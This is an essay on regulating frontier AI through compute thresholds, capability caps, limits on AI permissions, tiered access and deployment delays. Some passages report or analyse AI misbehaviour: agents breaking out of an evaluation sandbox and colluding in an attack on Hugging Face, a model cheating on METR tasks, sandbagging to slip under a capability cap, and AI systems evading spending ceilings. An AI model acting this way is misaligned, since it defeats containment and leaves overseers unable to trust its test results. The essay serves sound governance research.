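Taxes, permits and limits all need a quantity to apply to, and regulators of the most capable AI usually choose compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can refuse to provide them, whereas algorithms, data and trained models are easy to copy. Compute is easy to measure. A handful of companies dominate several steps in making the chips, so a government has few suppliers to deal with.

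A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about 58 days at 40% of their top speed. Including servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 70 megawatts, which would be hard to hide.

Developers can also estimate training compute before a model exists, when nobody can yet test its abilities or alignment. They plan large runs carefully because the runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that the company renting out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the developer's data or methods. A regulator worried about what a model might do during training, or about irreversible releases, has few other measures available in time.

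### Counting the operations

Developers covered by European law can follow the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In an annex, the European Commission gives two ways of estimating training compute, *C*. One starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* · *L* · *H* · *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* the fraction of that speed the chips reach on average. The other starts from the model and works for the most common kind of large language model:

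*C* ≈ 6 · *P* · *D*.

Here *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Austria's telecommunications regulator arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

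Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission counts fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and the compute used to generate private artificial data, even if the developer later discards that data. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. It allows estimates to be off by 30%, which is about how much algorithms would improve in three months if their efficiency tripled each year.

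### The laws in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold for the most capable general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. A developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute.

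President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a US federal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the same threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws, which place their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

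| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked |
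| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much as in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Takes effect in January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

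None of these laws forbids training a larger model. In California, a company that trains a model with 10^27 FLOP has the same duties as one that uses just over 10^26. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission must have grounds for acting against a particular model, and exceeding 10^25 FLOP does not by itself break the law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July 2026 amendments, which postponed other parts of the Act, left developers' duties for such models in place.

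For a developer with yearly sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million in California. A rational company might treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, although publicity and the prospect of stricter laws give it other reasons to comply.

### Proposals for caps

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute caps, which it calls "pause thresholds", as part of an international system for halting dangerous development. A panel of experts would regularly revise the thresholds as algorithms improve, based on tests of what models can do. The combined scheme of caps and taxes described earlier would also limit the size of individual training runs.

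Sastry and colleagues mention a cap that would be built into the hardware. Training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. If manufacturers made the connections between small groups of chips slow enough, owners could still run many modest jobs but could not efficiently combine all their chips for a single very large one. The paper's nineteen authors differ significantly on which of the policies it lists would be desirable.

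Heim and Koessler oppose using compute alone to decide which precautions a developer must ultimately take. They would allow a threshold to trigger some precautions immediately, such as strong protection against theft, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out not to need them. A cap does not allow this kind of correction, because a model above the cap is never trained and so cannot be shown to be safe.

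### Two kinds of error

A compute threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, because compute is only loosely related to risk. Heim and Koessler describe the relationship as a chain of three steps. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk. If each step had a correlation of 0.8 and compute were related to risk only through these steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5, and compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk.

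The cost of catching harmless models depends on what the law requires of models above the threshold. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $20 billion of harm, evaluating a model costs $5 million, and an evaluation prevents the harm half the time. Evaluating every model above the threshold is then worthwhile if more than one in 2,000 is dangerous. If the law instead bans those models, and each harmless one would have been worth $500 million, the ban is worthwhile only if more than roughly one in 40 is dangerous.

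The numbers are invented, but they show why a sensible threshold can be a bad cap. With these figures, dangerous models must be about fifty times as common to justify the cap as to justify the threshold. The gap is smaller if developers can respond to the cap by training slightly smaller models that are nearly as useful, though those models may also be nearly as dangerous. Heim and Koessler similarly conclude that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds.

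Missing a dangerous model may do more harm than restricting a safe one, though less visibly. Under a threshold, the missed model's developer has no special duty to look for the danger, and officials may first hear of the model after an accident. Under a cap, the model is legal, and the public may wrongly believe that the law prohibits it. The cap also pushes developers towards methods that get more ability out of less training compute, which are the methods that produce dangerous models below the cap.

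### Better algorithms

The main reason to expect more misses over time is that researchers keep finding better algorithms, which can train a model of a given ability with less compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train will take 10^26/3², or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. If it rises sixfold every year, the figure is about 2.8 × 10^24, well below even the European threshold.

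| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

Published estimates cover most of this range. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with the true figure probably between five and fourteen months. This means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the yearly gain was about fourfold. Later that year, Ho and other colleagues compared models by their scores on tests of ability and found somewhat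 faster progress.

The uncertainty is partly about what to measure. Heim and Koessler point out that there are few studies and that researchers disagree about which kind of performance to hold constant and when in a model's development to measure it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also argued in 2025 that much of the measured gain appears only in very large training runs. If so, small developers have gained less than the average in the table, and a threshold weakens more slowly for them.

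The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run will be one-sixteenth the size of the largest run two years later. It will then cover many models that are no longer especially advanced, while models with the abilities it was meant to catch can be trained with less compute than the threshold. A fixed FLOP threshold can therefore become too strict for following the most advanced models and too lax for catching a particular level of ability.

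More people also become able to build a given model over time. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices, and report that the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. If that trend continues and efficiency triples each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $4 million two years later.

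### Compute that the count misses

Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute when it runs. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt, often does better than the same model answering immediately. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. An answer of a thousand tokens then takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and one with a million tokens of reasoning takes a thousand times as much, but the model stays below the threshold in both cases.

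*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold counts training compute and that none imposes a duty based on compute used at run time. It also reports four ways Pistillo and Villalobos identified for a developer to match the abilities of the most advanced models while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, or using unusually large amounts of compute at run time.

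Unlike training compute, run-time compute is something the user has to pay for again with every task. That limits large-scale misuse by people with little money, but offers less protection when a single success would be enough, such as one effective weapon design. A cap on training would probably increase the use of run-time compute, because it would outlaw one route to greater ability and leave the other open.

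A newer, more capable model can need less training compute than an older one. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out several months earlier and was less capable on most measures. If that is right, a cap set between the two would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Epoch attributed the difference largely to OpenAI relying more on further training of a smaller model. It expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the case does not show that compute has stopped mattering.

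Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run, because later training usually took about 1% as much, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. That was reasonable in 2024, but such a count could miss a large part of the total once developers rely more heavily on reinforcement learning after the initial run. The European and Californian rules include later training. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian definition, which explicitly covers reinforcement learning.

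In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that the new model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities with less compute. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger model towards the new model's total. Suppose a company has trained a trillion-parameter model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it to write a trillion tokens of training material, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens that include this material, using another 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The official total for the smaller model is 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although its abilities derive partly from a training run more than ten times as large.

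A compute cap that everyone obeyed would be less vulnerable to distillation than a threshold, because developers would have no stronger model to learn from. But the cap would have to take effect before anyone trained such a model, and it would have to cover every developer whose models' outputs others could obtain.

Modification creates a similar gap. Slaughter and May explain that in Europe, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore use almost 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on the provider's duties. The original developer still has to assess the risks of the model it released, but it cannot foresee everything that others will do with it.

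Specialised models may be dangerous with far less compute. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters more. The revoked US order had a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Lower thresholds for particular fields bring many more developers under the rules, including university laboratories, and the evidence that more compute means more danger is weaker in those fields. Sastry and colleagues list such models among the limits of compute regulation.

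### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses but still defend compute thresholds, because they would use them only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations should then determine what precautions each model needs. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it begins the more demanding work of a full risk assessment.

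They also argue that the alternatives are worse for this purpose. Estimates of risk would be ideal but are highly immature. Tests of ability are closer to what matters, but developers can run them only after a model exists, and can choose tests that give favorable results. "Effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, requires information that companies keep secret and a performance standard that nobody has agreed on. By contrast, a developer using a given set of methods cannot cut training compute much without making its model less capable.

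The defence works better for false alarms than for misses. An evaluation can clear a harmless model that the filter caught, though this takes some time and money, but it can't catch a dangerous model that the filter never passed on. A first filter should therefore err on the side of catching too much, which is practical if the duties it triggers are light.

Critics doubt that compute can serve even this purpose for long. In 2024 Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, questioned how well it tracks risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators rely on companies' self-reported figures, and that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to check them. Compute may be verifiable in principle, as Heim and Koessler say, but a regulator who never checks it depends on the developer's honesty, much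 like a regulator who relies on the developer's own safety tests.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) raises the more fundamental objection that if extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements, developers with little compute will eventually come close to those with a great deal. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of a model's avoidable error. A developer with ten times its rival's compute has an error of 0.9 when the rival's is 1, a lead of 0.1. After both increase their compute a thousandfold, the lead is about 0.07. Restricting total compute might then fail to stop advanced abilities from becoming widely available.

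It is unclear how much a small lead matters, because abilities can jump while prediction error falls smoothly. The argument from diminishing returns also favours caps in one respect, because if the last tenfold increase in compute adds little ability, society loses little by forbidding it. Diminishing returns therefore weaken the claim that a cap makes a large difference, whether helpful or harmful.

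### Lowering the threshold or adding criteria

Regulators can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. This keeps it tied to roughly the same level of ability, but also brings in smaller companies and universities. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself against what they can do. The threshold could also adjust automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That would limit the number of developers covered, but would steadily exempt models whose abilities had once caused concern.

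Compute thresholds take time to update. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. With efficiency tripling each year, a one-year delay lets developers reach the targeted abilities with a third of the specified compute. The EU can move faster because the Commission can change the threshold on its own. The Act's explanatory text, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, calls for the Commission to adjust the threshold over time and add measures of ability.

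Additional criteria can narrow or widen a rule. The American states narrow theirs by reserving the heavier duties for developers that exceed both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue. This spares small companies, including any that have trained a dangerous model. The EU widens its rule by letting the Commission designate models below the compute threshold. The criteria the Commission must consider, listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the amount and quality of the data, and the kinds of input and output. Heim and Koessler also mention the number of users, which can show how many people a failure would affect, but only after release.

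If officials can designate additional models, they can cover a particular distilled or specialised model that the compute threshold misses without covering everyone who used a similar amount of compute, as a lower threshold would. This is less predictable for companies, which can calculate their FLOP in advance but can only guess whether officials will designate their models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. For duties such as reporting and evaluation, the best compromise seems to be a fairly low compute threshold with a power to add other models, since mistakes in either direction are easy to correct.

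A true cap is harder to maintain. Regulators could cap measured ability instead of compute, but they would then face the problems of testing. If they cap compute, they have to keep lowering the cap to hold ability where it is. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the cap would have to fall to 10^23 in a little over six years if efficiency triples every year, in less than four if it rises sixfold a year, and in almost twelve if it rises 1.8-fold. The European Commission generally treats a model that produces language or images as general-purpose only above 10^23 FLOP, and that much computing costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. The cap might slow the efficiency gains somewhat, because researchers need large runs to test some methods.

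## Capability caps

Better algorithms weaken a compute cap because they produce more capable systems with the same amount of computing. A capability cap avoids that problem, but the term covers two very different rules. One bars developers from building a system that scores above a set level on a measure of ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. This rule is only as reliable as the tests used to enforce it. The other allows the system but limits what it may do, such as how much money it may spend, which tools it may use or whether it may go online. It can work even if nobody knows how capable the system is, provided the operator can enforce the limits.

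### Limits on what a system may do

Economists study the second kind of rule as "delegation". A principal relies on an agent who knows more but wants something different. The principal cannot use payments to align their interests, so it decides in advance which actions the agent may choose from. As Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*, Bengt Holmström proved in 1977 that in a simple version of this problem, the best rule is to let the agent choose freely within a range. If the agent always wants to go further than the principal would like, the range needs only an upper limit.

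Take an AI system that makes purchases for a company. Each task calls for spending somewhere between nothing and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The system can see the right amount, *θ*, measured in thousands of dollars, and the company cannot. The system wants to spend *θ* + *b*, and the company's loss is the square of the gap between actual and right spending. If the company sets a ceiling *c*, the system spends what it likes when *θ* is below *c* − *b*, at a loss of *b*², and otherwise spends *c*, at a loss of (*c* − *θ*)². Averaged over all tasks,

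expected loss = (*c* − *b*)·*b*² + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³]/3.

Raising the ceiling slightly changes this by *b*² − (1 − *c*)² per unit, so the best ceiling is 1 − *b*. A system that overspends by $400 should have a ceiling of $600. That ceiling binds whenever the right amount is above $200, and the right amount then averages $600. When a task calls for $900, the ceiling is too low for both the company's and the system's objectives, but a higher one would let the system overspend on cheaper tasks. If *b* is a half or more, the company does best to fix spending at $500, regardless of the system's information.

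A company that cannot verify alignment does not know *b*. The best ceiling is then

*c* = 1 − √(mean of *b*²),

provided this is no lower than the largest possible *b*. (A lower ceiling would bind the most biased system on every task, and the formula for the loss would change.) Suppose the system is aligned, with *b* = 0, with probability 0.8, and overspends by $400 with probability 0.2.

| Ceiling | Loss if *b* = 0 | Loss if *b* = 0.4 | Expected loss |
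|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.160 | 0.032 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.023 |
| 0.82 (best) | 0.002 | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Chosen after learning *b* | 0 | 0.075 | 0.015 |

A ceiling of $1,000 has no effect, because no task calls for more. Lowering it to about $820 brings the company more than 70% of what it would gain from knowing *b*. The uniform cap on scale in the earlier example brought only an eighth of the gain from perfect identification. The ceiling does better because it hinders an aligned system only on the 18% of tasks that call for more than $820, whereas the cap on scale shrank every safe system. But a ceiling of $600, which would be right for a misaligned system, is no better on average than no ceiling.

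The best ceiling also depends only weakly on the probability of misalignment. If the true probability is 0.2, a company that believes it is 0.1 sets the ceiling at 0.87, and one that believes it is 0.4 sets the ceiling at 0.75. Neither mistake raises the expected loss by more than 6%. With the cap on scale, by contrast, overestimating the probability by a factor of two made people worse off than having no cap.

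A single ceiling isn't always the best rule. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives general conditions under which it is best to allow one unbroken range of actions, and shows that they hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) has an example where they fail. In a version of that example for the purchasing system, every task calls for either $400 or $900, with equal probability, and the system wants to spend $100 more than the task calls for. If the company permits only those two amounts, the system picks the right one every time. No ceiling can achieve this, because any ceiling that permits $900 also permits $500, which the system would spend on a $400 task.

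When a system makes several kinds of decision, a separate ceiling on each may not be best. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds cases in which the principal should fix the sum of two actions and let the agent choose the split. For example, a company might give its purchasing system one total budget for two departments, since a consistent bias towards spending more does not in itself favour either department.

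The calculation also requires knowing how often each situation arises. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss when the principal does not know this. A fixed ceiling then does no better than complete freedom or no freedom. With *b* at 0.4, the worst-case loss is 0.16, because any amount the system wants to spend and is allowed to spend is $400 too much for some task.

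The best rule that He and colleagues find lowers the worst-case loss to about 0.126. It always permits one modest default action, rules out anything slightly above it, and sometimes permits a higher range whose limits the principal draws at random. If the bias is unknown, the principal sets the rule for the largest bias it considers possible. Regulators are unlikely to set legal limits at random, but He and colleagues compare the structure to companies that approve routine spending freely and require managers to meet an extra condition before a major expansion. An AI system could similarly have a standard set of permissions and need separate approval for a large step beyond them.

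### Hostile and disobedient systems

In the standard model, a misaligned agent wants somewhat too much, whereas a hostile one would choose the most harmful action it was allowed. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a doctor who takes advice from an AI that may be trying to help or to do harm. In one example, a quarter of patients need a treatment, and the doctor gives the AI a single fact about each patient that separates 1% of them from the rest. A hostile AI can then cause at most 1% of patients to be treated wrongly, because a claim that most of the other 99% need treatment would contradict what the doctor already knows. A helpful AI can improve treatment only for the same 1%.

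Giving the AI influence over more patients raises the best possible result and worsens the worst one. The trade-off is harsher when about half of the patients need treatment, because the AI's false reports are then harder to rule out. So limiting the AI's influence protects best where people already have a fairly good idea of what to do without it.

The breadth of an AI's authority matters as well as its depth. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that handing an AI every possible decision is rational only if its values are nearly identical to one's own. Handing over one kind of decision can be worthwhile despite considerable misalignment, if the AI is accurate enough. Wider powers also change which decisions an AI faces. A system that can negotiate contracts will get into high-stakes negotiations that it would otherwise never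 face, and its performance on ordinary tasks is little evidence of how it would handle them.

The most serious omission in all these models is the possibility that the agent evades the cap. If half of the misaligned purchasing systems find a way round the ceiling, the best ceiling rises from 0.82 to 0.87, because it prevents less harm but restricts aligned systems as much as before. If all misaligned systems evade it, any ceiling below $1,000 restricts only aligned systems and reduces their benefit without preventing any harm.

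In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that measures AI agents' capabilities, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing, or running a model in a closed-off part of a computer system, as its only means of containment. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access and tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. These tests use current models, and a more capable successor may need stronger barriers.

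A limit on use also depends on who controls the model. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone can run a copy without the developer's restrictions. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests then offers little protection. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing.

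### Dangerous-capability levels

None of the laws described earlier forbids building a system above a set level of ability. The closest existing equivalents are the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. A framework typically lists several kinds of severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and describes a level of ability that would make each one much more likely. The company promises certain protections if a model reaches that level. According to Stelling and colleagues, a well-designed framework has a standard of protection for each measurable sign of danger, and the company commits to pausing if it cannot meet that standard.

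OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the Critical rating means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

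Two days later, OpenAI released Astra. Reaching the Critical level had triggered stronger safeguards but not a ban on the model. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the safeguards included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies and monitoring of how the model uses tools. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

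As Constantin's title indicates, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. A company may have good reasons to revise its framework when a model first approaches the highest level, since it then knows much more about what that level involves. But a limit does little to restrain a company that can change it just before it takes effect.

Anthropic has separate capability levels for help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with novel ones, and it calls the second level CB-2. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both can be true, because a model might help experts a good deal without enabling them to make a new kind of weapon. But an outsider would struggle to check whether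 a model has crossed the threshold. Nobody can ethically test this by having people build such a weapon, so evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence such as written tests and experts' opinions.

Stelling and colleagues independently graded twelve frameworks and found this sort of vagueness throughout. Anthropic scored highest, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Several companies judged risk relative to what competitors were doing, which could let standards fall across the industry. Some had weakened commitments between versions without explaining why.

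The same study suggests that companies could do considerably better without new science. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between current and best practice was largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. It was smallest in analysing and measuring risk, where even the best practices combined would score only 39%. A legal cap on capability would depend mostly on this area, the weakest.

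### What tests of ability miss

To enforce a bar on building, officials would have to establish that a system is below the limit. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test shows only that the model did not display it on that occasion. Better instructions, better tools or a little extra training may bring out an ability that the testers missed, so test results usually give a lower bound. (The error can also go the other way. If a model saw the test questions during training, it will score better than it should.)

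A regulator can use a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model's ability, but the margin can also block models that comply with the law. Suppose a law forbids models that can complete tasks taking a skilled person more than 40 hours, and testers may find as little as a quarter of a model's true ability. To catch every violation, officials must refuse any model that tests above 10 hours. They would then refuse a model whose true limit is 12 hours if its test happened to be accurate.

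METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has the model attempt the same tasks. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in a set, the results show that its ability is high but not how high. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because someone has to time skilled people on each one.

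METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026 ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither choice is obviously right for a cap, because a model that cheats has not done the work but has shown some ability, perhaps a worrying one. Under the 40-hour law, Sol would be well within the limit on the lowest estimate and at nearly seven times the limit on the highest. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026), that gap is about a year and a half of progress.

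METR said its June figures were not robust, so they shouldn't be treated as typical of all capability tests. But they come from applying one of the best-developed measures available to a leading model, and a court would find it hard to uphold a ban based on a number that varies by a factor of 25.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues list this among the ways advanced AI could undermine risk management. A legal cap would increase the danger because it would give the developer a reason not to test thoroughly. A system that aimed to be released would have a similar reason to hide its capabilities.

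Even if capabilities could be measured perfectly, a cap would block useful abilities along with dangerous ones. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. Attackers would need the same skill in finding flaws. A cap that barred models with that skill would have kept it from attackers but left the Firefox flaws unrepaired, at least until someone found them another way.

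### Is ability easier to measure than alignment?

The usual defence of capability caps is that, despite these difficulties, ability is still much easier to measure than alignment. There is a good argument for this, since a model that clearly succeeds once at breaking into a secure network has shown that it can, while a misaligned model could pretend to have good intentions in any number of trials.

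A capability cap requires evidence that a model lacks an ability. Testers must show that no reasonable method would bring the ability out, which resembles showing that no situation would bring out bad behaviour. But they have a stronger tool for detecting abilities, which is further training. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover it. Those models did not try to resist the retraining, and good demonstrations may not exist for tasks that no human can do. Even so, testers have no comparable way to force a model to reveal its goals.

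The advantage is greatest for models far from the limit. A small model that fails every part of a cyberattack, even after training on similar tasks, is very unlikely to be able to carry out the whole attack. Close to the limit, officials will often be unable to rule out that the model has crossed it, as OpenAI was in August. They can then treat the model as over the limit until the developer shows otherwise through further tests. Like a wide safety margin, this reduces the risk of missing a dangerous system but holds back more harmless ones.

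The defence is stronger for capability levels that trigger protections than for a ban, because only with protections can developers correct a mistake later. Compute thresholds have the same advantage over compute caps. A ban would also force developers to test repeatedly during training to know when to stop.

### Access by type of user

The same ability can help one person and harm another, so a regulator might limit who may use it. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Systems for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and be open to anyone, even anonymously. Systems for research and development would require registration and identity checks that get stricter as ability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, their use would be recorded, and developers could not publish the weights.

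A system's tier would depend on its ability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these indicated different tiers, the highest would apply, so a company could not avoid the rules by calling a powerful agent a teaching aid. Autonomy counts separately because a system with modest test scores can still do damage if it works unsupervised for long periods, acquires resources or starts other agents. Toh and Jain would have an independent evaluation body define the tiers, so the scheme would still face the measurement problems described above. However, an error would usually change the terms of access to a system rather than prevent the system from existing.

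OpenAI already applies a version of tiered access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers only to approved customers doing authorised security work. In the delegation model, tiers set different ceilings for groups that the principal can tell apart. Tiered access seems a good answer to misuse, since checking who customers are and what work they do is far easier than checking an AI system's goals. It does much less about misalignment, because a trustworthy customer may still be running a system with goals of its own.

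Toh and Jain therefore pair their tiers with a separate capability cap, above which nobody should build or deploy a system. They concede that restricting the most capable systems concentrates power, and that some weights will leak and some developers will publish theirs anyway.

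## Delaying deployment in order to learn

A deployment delay ends by itself, unlike a limit on a system's abilities or permissions, which stays in place until somebody changes it. The usual reason to delay is that people will know more by the time the delay ends. Whether that justifies the wait depends on whether society can undo a release that turns out badly and whether people learn anything by waiting.

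Suppose an AI system would bring benefits of $1 billion a year, with a 20% chance that it also causes $4 billion of harm a year. On average it is worth $0.2 billion a year, or $4 billion in total at a discount rate of 5%. Nobody can remove it once it is in use, but waiting a year would reveal whether it is harmful. If a regulator waits and then releases the system only if it is harmless, the expected value is about $15.2 billion, almost four times that of releasing it now. Economists call the difference an option value, because the regulator keeps the option of not releasing the system.

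If the regulator could withdraw the system later, releasing it immediately would be worth about $15.4 billion, slightly more than waiting. If a year's wait revealed nothing, it would only delay the $4 billion.

### A model of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology, which produces *Q*_O, or a new one, which produces *αQ*_N and improves faster. The new technology may eventually turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. From then on, every sector *i* that uses it causes damage of *δ*ᵢ*Q*_N a year, which is at least as much as it produces. Most sectors would want to switch back, but each has a probability *η* of being unable to. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to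 remove even if they prove to harm learning.

Let *μ* be the probability people assign to a disaster being on its way. If one is, it arrives at a rate of *λ* per year, so every quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming:

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology when

*αQ*_N − *Q*_O > *μλη* · [*Q*_O/(*ρ* − *g*_O) + (*δ*ᵢ − *α*)*Q*_N/(*ρ* − *g*_N)].

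The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector loses. It loses the old technology's output, because it can no longer switch back, plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate is *ρ*, and *g*_O and *g*_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

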